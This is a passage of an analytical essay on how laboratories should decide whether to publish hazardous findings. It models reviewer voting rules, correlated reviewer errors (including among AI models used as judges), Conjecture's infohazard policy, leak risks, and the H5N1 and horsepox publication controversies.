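To see which votes justify publication at that ratio, consider what an approval is worth as evidence. A reviewer approves 84 per cent of good findings and 16 per cent of harmful ones, so her approval multiplies the odds that the finding is good by 84/16, or about 5.3. An objection divides the odds by the same amount and cancels one approval. The group should publish when

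5.3^(approvals − objections) > stakes ratio

A three-to-two vote leaves one net approval, which corresponds to a ratio of 5.3. A four-to-one vote leaves three, which corresponds to about 149, and a unanimous vote leaves five, which corresponds to about 4,190. Each number is the ratio at which the group should start asking for a stronger vote.

| Stakes ratio | Best rule for five reviewers |
|---|---|
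| About 0.2 to 5 | Three of five |
| About 5 to 149 | Four of five |
| About 149 to 4,190 | All five |
| Above about 4,190 | Silence |

Below 0.2, two approvals are enough, and for findings that are almost certainly beneficial it is best to let any reviewer release them.

At a ratio of 20, the laboratory should therefore require four approvals. If publishing every good finding would produce 100 units of benefit, the four-of-five rule secures about 82 and loses 6 to harmful releases, for a net gain of 76. The net gain is 35 under a simple majority, 42 under unanimity and zero under silence. Letting any one person release a finding would produce a net loss of more than 1,000.

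The four-of-five rule already puts a burden of proof on people who want to publish, so a separate presumption in favour of secrecy is unnecessary and could count the same danger twice. If the laboratory requires four approvals because harm is much larger than benefit, and also tells each reviewer to object when in doubt for the same reason, it will withhold far more than the stakes justify.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the general version in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, where they asked how many members of a committee should have to approve a project for it to be accepted. Their measure of project quality is the stakes ratio, with profits and losses in place of benefits and harms. When it equals one and members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, a majority is best. If the projects are worse, the committee should require more approvals.

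They also showed that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number should rise more slowly than the committee's size. When the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, each extra pair of members adds about one to the number required. Because only the difference between approvals and objections matters, a laboratory with a stakes ratio of 20 needs four approvals out of five but only 12 out of 21. Always requiring 80 per cent approval would be much too strict for the larger group.

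Sah and Stiglitz did not say when a committee should reject everything. They assumed that at least one voting rule would make a profit, which is reasonable for a viable business but excludes the option of silence. By the same method, silence is best when even a unanimous vote to publish is too weak to outweigh the stakes. For these five reviewers, that happens when the ratio is above about 4,190.

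All these thresholds assume that the reviewers' accuracy does not depend on the size of the harm. In the model of the curse, large harms are easier to recognise, so a majority is safer against them than the table suggests. If the harm is three times a reviewer's typical error, one reviewer misses it about once in 740 cases, and a majority of five almost never does.

But some of the largest harms may be the hardest to judge, because they depend on long chains of events that nobody has seen before. Suppose the reviewers are right only 60 per cent of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a unanimous vote multiplies them by 7.6, so silence is best at any ratio above 7.6. A defender of silence can therefore cite weak judgement as well as great harm. But if the reviewers judge that badly, the laboratory has good reason to look for better ones before it gives up on publishing.

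### When one vote matters only if everyone else agrees

The table also assumed that reviewers vote according to their own impressions. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed why sensible people might not do so under a unanimity rule. They were writing about juries, where many people expect unanimity to protect innocent defendants.

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who thinks a finding is harmful. Suppose the stakes ratio is 1 and all five reviewers must approve. Her vote makes a difference only if the other four have approved, because otherwise the finding stays private whatever she does. If those four voted honestly, their approvals multiply the odds that the finding is good by about 790. Her unfavourable impression divides the odds by 5.3, which still leaves them at 149 to 1 in favour, so she should approve the finding even though it looks harmful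 to her.

The other reviewers can reason in the same way, and approvals then carry less information. Under unanimity, the group reaches a stable pattern when a reviewer with an unfavourable impression approves about 54 per cent of the time. The group then withholds 32 per cent of good findings and releases 8.5 per cent of harmful ones, compared with the 0.01 per cent of harmful findings it would release if everybody voted honestly. A majority vote would reduce both error rates to 3.1 per cent. Under majority rule, a reviewer has no reason to vote against her impression, because her vote matters only when the others are split two against two and their votes cancel out.

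Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity can make both kinds of mistake common, and that a larger jury may convict the innocent more often. In this example, two reviewers would release 2.5 per cent of harmful findings, five would release 8.5 per cent, and twenty would release 12 per cent. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper, uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the result that the chance of convicting an innocent person under unanimity never falls to zero, however large the jury.

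The reviewers in this example are following the principle of conformity as it applies to people with a veto, and they get a better overall result than they would by vetoing everything that looked harmful. This is dangerous for a laboratory that chose unanimity because it believed that practically nothing harmful could get through.

When the stakes are high enough to make unanimity the best rule, reviewers have no reason to vote against their own impressions. At a ratio above 149, four approvals no longer outweigh a reviewer's own unfavourable impression, so she should object. But if a laboratory requires unanimity for ordinary findings, reviewers may have reason to vote against their impressions.

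People have voted this way in experiments. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) describes groups of three or six people who faced a problem like a jury's. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence.

Real reviewers can also talk to each other. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* examined communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, which the simplest models leave out. If reviewers who share a goal state their impressions before the formal vote, they can see that four of the five are favourable, agree that this is enough at a ratio of 20, and approve the finding unanimously. The unanimity rule then works like the four-of-five rule. This depends on people speaking frankly, which a veto may not encourage. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*,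 that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

### Shared blind spots

So far we have assumed that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which favours every kind of vote over silence. But five people from the same laboratory may all overlook the same use for a finding, and this possibility is the strongest argument for silence.

Suppose that all five reviewers share a single judgement one time in ten, and otherwise judge independently. The shared judgement is right 84 per cent of the time, as each reviewer's is. The five then unanimously approve a harmful finding about 1.6 per cent of the time. Nearly all of those approvals come from the shared judgement, because five independent mistakes coincide only once in about 10,000 cases. A unanimous vote therefore multiplies the odds that a finding is good by only 29, instead of 4,190, and silence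 is better than unanimity at any ratio above 29.

A vote of four to one is stronger evidence because the disagreement proves that the reviewers did not share a judgement, so the vote is still worth 149. A rule that accepts either four or five approvals therefore beats silence up to a ratio of about 45. With this blind spot, unanimity is never the best rule, because it rejects divided votes, which are the most trustworthy, and accepts only unanimous ones, which a shared mistake could have produced.

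Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed the same effect in *Too good to be true*. In one of their examples, witnesses try to pick out the criminal from a police line-up, and one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that they usually choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect was initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95 per cent certain. After a certain point, each additional witness who agrees makes it more likely that the line-up was badly run.

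Gunn and colleagues connected this with an ancient Jewish rule. A court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict him, because the lack of dissent suggested that they had missed something in his favour. A laboratory could hardly copy the rule, since its reviewers would soon learn to supply one objection for appearances. But it could treat quick and complete agreement as a reason to consult someone with a different background.

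Adding more people of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) points out that enough fallible people, suitably arranged, can make perfect decisions if their judgements are better than random, and that only the cost prevents this. That no longer holds if they sometimes all make the same mistake. With the one-in-ten blind spot, even if the laboratory consulted a thousand reviewers and chose the best threshold, no result would justify publishing at a ratio above about 62.

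A worse blind spot makes silence even more attractive. Suppose that one time in ten, none of the reviewers knows about a technique that makes the finding dangerous, and they all approve it whatever its effects. A unanimous vote is then worth only 4.8, slightly less than the approval of a single independent reviewer. The four-of-five rule is better than silence only up to a ratio of about 8.

Nobody seems to know how often reviewers of dangerous research make the same mistakes, so the one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. Researchers have measured shared errors among AI models, which a laboratory might use as cheap reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges.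 When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected of independent judges.

Kohli estimated that panels of people were roughly twice as independent as the models. The comparison favors the people because their majority view was also the answer key, so a majority of them could never be wrong together. Human reviewers who have worked together for years may do worse.

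Better models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On one set of 400 questions about which of two responses was better, the models were right 92 per cent of the time on average. But all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance, and together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company.

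Hossain and colleagues made a panel of six of the strongest models more varied by adding five weaker ones, which doubled the amount of independent information. However, the larger panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent that the three models achieved by themselves. A laboratory should look for reviewers who think differently, but gains little from an outsider who understands the subject much less well.

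If three of five reviewers trained in the same group and tend to miss the same dangers, the laboratory can give more weight to approvals from the other two. Hossain and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment worked better when a small group of models shared errors, while discounting similar votes worked better when most of them did. They then built a tool that used a few questions with known answers to choose among these methods and a plain majority vote. On eight new sets of questions, it chose the plain majority every time. A laboratory will have far fewer past cases in which it knows whether a finding proved harmful, so it has even less basis for elaborate weighting.

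### Catastrophic and unknown stakes

The stakes ratio may be in the millions for findings that could contribute to a catastrophe. Even then, silence would not be necessary if the reviewers were independent. At a ratio of one million, approval from all nine of nine reviewers would be enough to justify publication, but good findings would get it only about a fifth of the time. Approval from 15 of 21 reviewers is equally strong evidence, and requiring at least that many would withhold only 4 per cent of good findings.

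These figures are unrealistic because reviewers can make the same mistakes. If there is a 1 per cent chance that every reviewer will overlook a given danger, at least 1 per cent of harmful findings will get through any rule that allows publication after a unanimous vote. No such rule can justify publishing at a ratio above 100. To publish at a ratio of one million, the laboratory would need to know that all its reviewers miss the same danger less than once in a million cases. It will never review enough findings to learn that from experience, so silence is the right rule for findings with such a ratio.

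This argument covers fewer findings than it may seem to, because a terrible harm produces a high stakes ratio only when the possible benefit is much smaller. The airborne HIV variant plausibly has a high ratio, since a pandemic would be much worse than a delay in vaccine research. But the benefits of alignment research may be on the same scale as its harms. Suppose a finding is equally likely to raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by two in a million or to lower it by one in a million. The stakes ratio is then 2 however bad the catastrophe would be, and a majority vote is the best rule.

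Reviewers often will not know the ratio of harm to benefit. They may not need a precise figure, because the four-of-five rule is best for any ratio from about 5 to 149 if their errors are independent. The choice is harder when they cannot tell whether the ratio is 1 or 10,000. If the benefit is fixed and only the size of the harm is uncertain, they should use the average harm. For example, a 90 per cent chance that the ratio is 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 10,000 give an average of about 1,000, almost all of which comes from the less likely possibility. If the reviewers are independent, a ratio of 1,000 calls for unanimity.

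This is a sound reason for caution, but it can lead to too much withholding. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the ratio is ten million brings the average to about 10,000, which is enough to favor withholding. An imaginative reviewer could find such a chance in almost any paper. She could usually also imagine a small chance that the paper would help prevent a disaster, and if she leaves that out, she will withhold nearly everything. A group that refuses to estimate the ratio still has to decide, and if it keeps a finding secret despite five independent approvals, it is acting as though the ratio were above 4,190.

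Estimates of the stakes can also change quickly while the finding stays the same. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He had been right about the physics, but a panel made up only of physicists might have shared his mistake about what governments would do with it.

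## Setting up a review: who decides, what they see and how secrets leak

The comparison of voting rules assumed that the reviewers had seen the finding and that it stayed private unless they voted to release it. A real laboratory has to choose the reviewers, decide what to show them and rely on them to keep quiet. Conjecture's internal policy of July 2022 is a good example because it combines default secrecy with group review and the company published almost all of it.

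### How Conjecture's policy works

Under the policy, every project at Conjecture has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know about it | Who must agree before it moves to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a list | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | A loosely defined group, such as the staff of Conjecture and of one other organisation | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
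| Public | Anyone | |

The policy applies only to information that could speed up progress towards AGI, so nobody may use it to hide something merely embarrassing. Conjecture prefers to classify whole projects, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. The drawback is that harmless ideas in a secret project become secret too, unless everyone who knows the secret agrees in writing to an exception.

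Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, is the "appointed infohazard coordinator" and has access to every secret. The company wanted someone who could settle doubtful cases, and thought its chief executive should have a complete picture of its work. Everyone else should know only what they need to know, and ideally not even how many secret projects exist. If the researcher with the training trick worked at Conjecture, she would take it to Leahy or to her project's leader. They could set up a separate secret project for the trick and leave her work on how networks acquire their goals public.

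Anyone can ask for a new project to start as a secret, and Leahy bears the burden of proof if he wants to refuse. Even without a request, a project that could "conceivably" lead to capabilities progress should start as a secret. The person asking for secrecy bears the burden only when they want to make an existing public or private project secret, partly because a late withdrawal attracts attention.

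Conjecture's list of presumptive hazards includes code, new techniques and theories for training networks faster. It also includes the news that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose, or is interested in using one. How much attention this news would draw to the technique depends on who shares it. Developers would learn a lot from the choices of a leading laboratory, but Conjecture had started only four months earlier with eight people, according to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). The rule also makes it hard for Conjecture's engineers to ask the inventor of a published method for help when they cannot get it to work, because asking would reveal Conjecture's interest.

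### Easy to hide, hard to release

One person's request is normally enough to make a new project secret, but everyone on the project must consent to its release. A secret project has to become private before it can become public. Each member can therefore veto either step, Leahy can veto the first, and only the outsiders decide by something like a majority.

Suppose a secret project has four members, and that they and Leahy each judge a finding correctly 84 per cent of the time, like the reviewers in the earlier examples. If they make independent mistakes and vote as they think, all five approve a good finding 42 per cent of the time. The policy does not define a "strong majority", but if it means four out of five outsiders, about 35 per cent of good findings reach the public. With nine members instead of four, only 15 per cent do. The additional vetoes buy almost no safety, because even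 the smaller group would release a harmful finding less than once in a million times. (Real reviewers share blind spots, so they would do much worse than that, but more vetoes from the same team would not help.)

A commenter on Conjecture's forum post noted that the more people at the company know a secret, the harder it becomes to share it with the rest of the staff, although a secret that many people already know is usually less worth keeping.

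Another commenter, who worked at an organisation called Lightcone, disliked consensus decisions in any company that needs to move fast. The commenter's suggestions included letting one person own the decision but allowing several colleagues together to veto it. In the model, if the owner must approve and any two of four colleagues can block, the group releases 0.2 per cent of harmful findings and withholds 26 per cent of good ones, compared with 58 per cent under unanimity. Requiring any four approvals out of five does slightly better, releasing 0.3 per cent of harmful findings and withholding 18 per cent of good ones, but one owner may be quicker.

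Speed matters because, under a unanimity rule, a missing answer has the same effect as an objection. If each of five people has a 90 per cent chance of answering on time, all five do so only 59 per cent of the time. The Lightcone commenter warned that outsiders expected to take days often take months, and suggested asking them to promise an answer within, say, a month. The commenter also proposed deadlines for the coordinator, such as two days to decide on a new collaborator and five working days to comment on a change to a project's level.

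It is unclear whether any outsiders ever agreed to serve. In the forum post, Conjecture named four well-known alignment researchers as examples of people it was considering, and said it was still contacting candidates. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another version of the same document, names nobody, although its rules on violations still refer to a list of "Trusted Sources". It also omits the forum post's promise to write better guidelines for assigning levels after some months of trial. If nobody had agreed to serve, staff would have had to find willing outsiders each time they wanted to publish something private.

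### How it worked in practice

There is little public evidence about the policy's results. In November 2022 Conjecture reported that the policy bound all employees and that many people had praised it. No other organisation had publicly adopted anything similar, and the company knew of only one that had done so privately. This was a setback, since the policy was partly meant to let researchers at different organisations speak more freely by having them follow similar rules. Conjecture did not say how many projects were secret or how many it had released.

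In the same report, Conjecture announced that it would publish faster, including imperfect and sometimes even stupid work, to get more criticism. Hazardous information was exempt. The exemption follows from the policy, but it meant that the ideas Conjecture considered most powerful would get the least criticism.

Beren (2023), a former head of research at the company, gave a more critical account in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, describing problems he had seen in AI safety. He had since worked at another safety organisation, and he does not say where each problem occurred. He initially favoured secrecy and still thought that someone who found a completely new way to train networks a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

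Beren often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, then found that it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. People who think an idea is dangerous have little reason to search the literature for it, because they don't intend to pursue it. So they never learn that it is old or doesn't work, and they come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to have. Beren added that concerns about hazards sometimes stopped people from sharing public papers, so alignment researchers knew less about the latest capabilities research than they otherwise would have.

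Conjecture had foreseen one of the social problems. Its policy states that access to a secret is no sign of status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one does not. But Beren found that secrets became associated with status anyway. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both clever and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is worthless without seeing it. Secrecy also made it easier for leaders to avoid questions, since they could say that the reasons for a decision were too hazardous to explain.

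This is one person's recollection, without a count of cases. He could judge only the ideas people eventually showed him, and they may have been more willing to show him the harmless ones. Still, a head of research sees more secrets than most, and his explanation could be right even if everyone was honest. A laboratory that never tests its claims of danger will keep the exaggerated ones along with the accurate ones.

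### How secrets leak

Showing findings to more people can bring more criticism, but Conjecture limited this because "trust does not scale". If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. With 95 per cent reliability it is 21 per cent, and with 90 per cent it is 4 per cent. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak. This follows if people are 90 or 95 per cent reliable, but at 99 per cent the secrets would probably be kept. These figures are also for keeping every secret, so any particular finding is safer than they suggest.

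A review needs far fewer than 30 people. Five reviewers who are each 99 per cent reliable add about a 5 per cent chance of a leak. For harmful findings only, the table compares this risk with the benefit of a majority vote. It counts a leak as publication, which exaggerates the danger because many leaks reach only a few people.

| Reviewers | Harmful findings the vote releases | Withheld findings that leak | Harmful findings that get out either way |
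|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| 7 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| 21 | 0.01% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

A panel of five reviewers works best on these assumptions. A panel of 21 would do very well if only the voting mattered, but its leaks would make it worse than letting the researcher decide alone, which releases 15.9 per cent of harmful findings. The reviewers' reliability in keeping secrets matters even more than their number. Five reviewers are better than the researcher alone only if each has at least about a 97 per cent chance of keeping the secret. At 95 per cent, they would let out about a quarter of harmful findings.

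A laboratory can reduce the risk by consulting the five reviewers one at a time and stopping as soon as three agree. The decision is the same as if all five had voted, but on average only 3.5 people see the finding. Reviewers also have to keep the secret for as long as it remains dangerous. If each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet in any given year, the chance of a leak from five reviewers over five years is 22 per cent.

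Nobody seems to have measured how reliable such reviewers are. The calculation also treats every leak as a random slip, whereas Conjecture's examples suggest that the risk varies with people's circumstances. Most of its staff were young, and many were immigrants who did much of their socialising with colleagues. Someone whose main project is secret, and whose closest friends at work are not on it, is under more strain and more likely to talk. The company therefore considered giving everyone at least one project that wasn't secret, but did not promise this. A commenter on Conjecture's post suggested preparing approved statements about secret work in advance, so that staff would not have to improvise when asked.

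Other leaks happen because people disagree about the danger. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* considers a researcher who hears an idea from a worried colleague and thinks the worry is absurd. ("Exfohazard" is the post's word for information harmless to know but dangerous if it becomes widely known.) The researcher may feel free to repeat the idea, perhaps in an article explaining why it doesn't matter. If everyone does this, either the ideas that really are dangerous leak too, or people stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them.

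Such leaks could defeat a review completely. In a three-to-two vote against publication, two reviewers think the finding would do good. If outvoted reviewers feel free to share what they have seen, any one of the five can release a finding, and a harmful one gets out 58 per cent of the time, as often as if nobody had voted. Reviewers should therefore promise, before they see a finding, to accept the outcome of the vote, and a laboratory should not show the finding to anybody who refuses.

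The promise needs a limit, or a worried colleague could forbid people to discuss subjects they already knew about. Under the post's rule, a person may speak if she already knew the idea or later discovers it independently. A commenter added that if she would have found it herself in a week, she should have to keep quiet only for a week. The post's author saw a weakness in the exception, since hearing an idea may steer a person's own research towards it without her noticing. A laboratory could partly deal with this by asking each reviewer to write down what she already knows about the subject before she reads the finding.

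### Who should be in the group

Bostrom and colleagues proposed giving a vote to the people able to carry out an act, but they considered a case in which this looks unfair. Two of the three people able to act think they should, while almost all of the millions of others affected think it would do harm. A vote among everyone affected seems morally better. Only a few researchers are able to publish the training trick, but publishing it would affect more or less everyone.

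The result of a vote on whether to release information can depend on who votes, as Daniel Ellsberg's case shows. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues thought that outcome might seem undesirable. They suggested that the principle of conformity need not have stopped him if the voters included outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak.

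But outsiders could not have judged the documents without knowing what was in them, and once enough outsiders knew, the documents would no longer have been secret. Ellsberg could only imagine their verdict. Anyone who already wants to publish can easily imagine a public that agrees, so an imaginary vote is weak protection against the curse. The example is more useful as a reason to ask how people become insiders. Ellsberg's colleagues had security clearances from the government that was fighting the war, and could lose their careers by opposing it. The staff of an AI laboratory have likewise chosen to work there, and may own shares in it.

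A laboratory can give outsiders a real say by separating two questions: what a finding would enable people to do, and how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. Answering the first takes technical knowledge and access to the finding. Outsiders can help settle the second in advance without either, using invented cases. This is better than sending them a vague summary of the real finding, since even the news that training costs can be halved may prompt a rival to look for the method.

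A few outsiders should still see the finding itself, under a promise of secrecy. They need to differ from the insiders, because a majority vote reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. The four people Conjecture gave as examples were all alignment researchers who had commented on its policy before it was published. They would probably have shared Conjecture's concern about speeding up AI, and some of its blind spots. Beren also expected such groups of trusted insiders to become overloaded with requests, and thought they were unlikely to produce most of the important insights. He pointed out that Albert Einstein was a patent clerk who could not have contributed to physics if only professors at a few elite universities had been allowed to read it.

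It would be useful to include someone who builds AI systems professionally in the review, because they may know that a supposedly new technique is years old and that other groups have given up on it. They may also be the person best able to use the technique if it works, so a reviewer with no stake in a competing developer would be safer. The reviewer could first search the literature without seeing all the details.

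The finding's authors understand it best, but their judgement may suffer because publication would help their careers, or because having a dangerous secret would make them look important. They can also publish without permission, and may do so if a review ignores them. Conjecture gives each author a veto over publication, which protects against eager colleagues but not against excessive caution. It would be better for the authors to explain the finding, answer questions and cast at most two of the votes on a panel of five. All reviewers should declare whether they would gain from publishing or withholding the finding.

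### What a review needs

A review needs a written test, or its standard will vary with the reviewers' mood. Conjecture's policy gives examples of hazards but no threshold. In one of its scenarios, an employee who doesn't know whether an experiment might improve capabilities should assume it is risky. In another, an employee who thinks the chance is very small, and that the idea would help alignment, may discuss it freely. Most real cases fall between these, so two sensible employees could treat the same idea in opposite ways.

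Beren proposed that people should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence for four things:

- It improves capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community doesn't already know it.
- There is no reason to expect it to help safety more than capabilities, because it is purely about capabilities.

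The test would make most alignment research public, including the researcher's work on how networks acquire their goals. It would keep the training trick secret if she had tried it in a full-sized training run, but not if she had tried it only on a small model, even though any large developer could try it at full size. An early theory of the kind MIRI was working on could hardly ever qualify for secrecy. The requirement that an idea have no safety value is too strict, since an idea might help safety slightly and capabilities enormously. A laboratory could keep the question about novelty, which a literature search can answer, and replace the others with estimates of how much the finding would help safety and capabilities.

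The laboratory should also set the voting rule before anyone sees the finding. If three reviewers approve and two object, the finding is published under a majority rule but withheld under a four-of-five rule, so anyone who picks the rule after the vote can determine the result. The rule should also cover missing votes, by providing for a substitute reviewer or a smaller panel after a deadline, so that one slow reviewer can't decide the matter.

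Every decision to withhold a finding needs a review date. Conjecture's quarterly review covered the policy's wording and the access lists, but it did not require anyone to ask whether each secret was still worth keeping. A reasonable date is when the reviewers expect someone else to have found the same thing, since after that secrecy mostly handicaps the people keeping it. For ordinary findings, secrecy could end on that date unless the reviewers vote to renew it. The few findings with catastrophic stakes should stay private until someone decides otherwise, because releasing one through an overlooked deadline could do irreversible harm.

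A record of decisions makes it possible to check the reviewers' judgment. It should include their votes, their reasons and some testable predictions. If the reviewers expected twenty withheld tricks to remain unknown elsewhere for three years, and other groups published fifteen of them within one year, the reviewers would learn that they had been overrating their secrets. Beren thought people in this position never learn this. Records can leak, and Conjecture told staff to share secret information by word of mouth where possible. But a record can describe why the reviewers thought a technique was dangerous without explaining how to carry it out.

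Finally, people need someone independent to appeal to, because those who control secrets can use secrecy to protect themselves. Beren warned that a cynical leader could use claims of hazard to stop employees from discussing bad behaviour with each other, or to threaten whistleblowers. At Conjecture, Leahy decided whether an employee had leaked information intentionally, and an intentional leak meant immediate dismissal. If Leahy came under suspicion, a fellow founder would judge the case, possibly with outside help. An employee who thought both were wrong had no independent person to turn to. Someone in Ellsberg's position, who believes secrecy is hiding misconduct, is less likely to go straight to a newspaper if they can appeal to someone independent first.

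There should be only one appeal, and it should go to people who did not make the original decision. If a researcher could take a harmful finding to five independent panels in succession, and any of them could release it, the chance of release would rise from 3 per cent to about 15 per cent, nearly as high as if she had decided alone.

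## How publication reviews have worked in biology

Biologists have much more experience than AI researchers of reviewing hazardous findings before publication. They have also seen authors try one panel after another, as when a paper on making horsepox virus went to three journals before one published it. Most of the deliberations were private, and nobody knows what would have happened if the reviewers had decided differently. But the cases reveal problems that a voting model leaves out, such as who briefs the voters and whether anyone checks a decision afterwards.

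### A board that changed its mind

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that the H5N1 bird flu virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals. H5N1 seldom passes from one person to another, but Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures in which 454 of 860 people with confirmed infections had died. Details of the altered viruses might help somebody start a pandemic, but might also help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds before it reached people.

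The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the American government, reviewed the papers. In December 2011 it recommended publishing both with significant redactions and giving the full details only to selected scientists, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. A blog post, Avian Flu Diary's *ScienceInsider* (2012), describes this decision as unanimous.

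The board reversed itself on March 30, 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous recommendation to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. The health secretary accepted both recommendations on April 20, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

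The board reversed its position partly because of new information. It considered the revised papers, flu specialists' opinions, unpublished data on the disease and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). Fouchier told reporters that in his revised paper he had made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets and had written more about the public health benefits, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*.

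The board's original plan had also proved impractical. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) explains that nobody found a workable way to share the details only with experts who needed them. American export controls apply to research that is not published openly, so they would have kept the details from health researchers abroad. By March the board's options were therefore closer to full publication or none, and a member could vote for full publication without believing that the papers had become harmless.

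In a leaked letter, Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, accused officials of planning the meeting to make the board reverse its earlier decision, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, rejected the charge. Its associate director Amy Patterson replied that he had misunderstood some of the facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News. Several members also told reporters that they had not approved the final wording of the board's report, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*.

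Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the meeting was closed and some of the evidence was secret, but it affects how much weight the vote deserves. In the voting model, a margin of six approvals would justify publication at a stakes ratio of about 22,000 if the members judged independently. These members had met together and heard the same briefings, so a slanted agenda could have swayed many of them at once. The six dissenting votes are some evidence that it did not sway everyone.

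A laboratory should expect the same difficulty. Its reviewers may need confidential information, such as what a rival already knows, and whoever supplies it can influence every vote. One safeguard is to let an opponent and a supporter of publication each choose some of the experts and documents. The reviewers should also approve the written account of their decision.

The H5N1 case is encouraging because it shows that withheld findings need not stay secret forever. The board went from recommending redaction to recommending full release in just over three months. However, the researchers wanted to publish, two journals were waiting, and governments were arguing about the papers in public, so many people had reasons to reopen the question. A laboratory that withholds a finding no outsider has heard of has to create that pressure itself, and setting a review date is a useful way to do so.

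### Horsepox and the third journal

In 2016 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from scratch. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Tonix, an American pharmaceutical company, paid for the work because it hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that a published account would help somebody recreate smallpox.

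The work did not escape review. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, list the approvals and advice they obtained, and others have described what the journals did. ("Dual-use" research is research that people could use for harm as well as good.)

| Reviewers | What they considered | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| University biosafety officers | The experiment | Approved it |
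| WHO's smallpox research committee | The finished work, in November 2016 | Heard about it, but nobody had sought their approval |
| Four Canadian federal agencies | The paper, at the authors' request | Evaluated it and gave advice |
| Two leading journals | The paper, by July 2017 | Declined it |
| A committee at the journal PLOS ONE | The paper, before January 2018 | Approved it unanimously |

At least one of the two journals that declined the paper noted that it would raise biosecurity concerns, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (August 2017) predicted that the paper would most likely be published anyway, and it was published five months later.

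In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) identified the underlying problem: even if several journals reject a paper because it is dangerous, only one has to accept it for it to be published. Suppose that each journal would reject a harmful paper four times in five, and that they judge independently. An author who can try three journals then has a 49 per cent chance of getting the paper published, and one who can try ten has an 89 per cent chance. The journals are therefore in a unilateralist situation even if each has a careful committee.

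The horsepox rejections were not judgments on safety alone, because leading journals turn down most papers, often for lack of novelty. PLOS ONE, by contrast, asks its reviewers to judge whether the science is sound, not how important it is. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR that a patent application would have made the work public even if no journal had published it.

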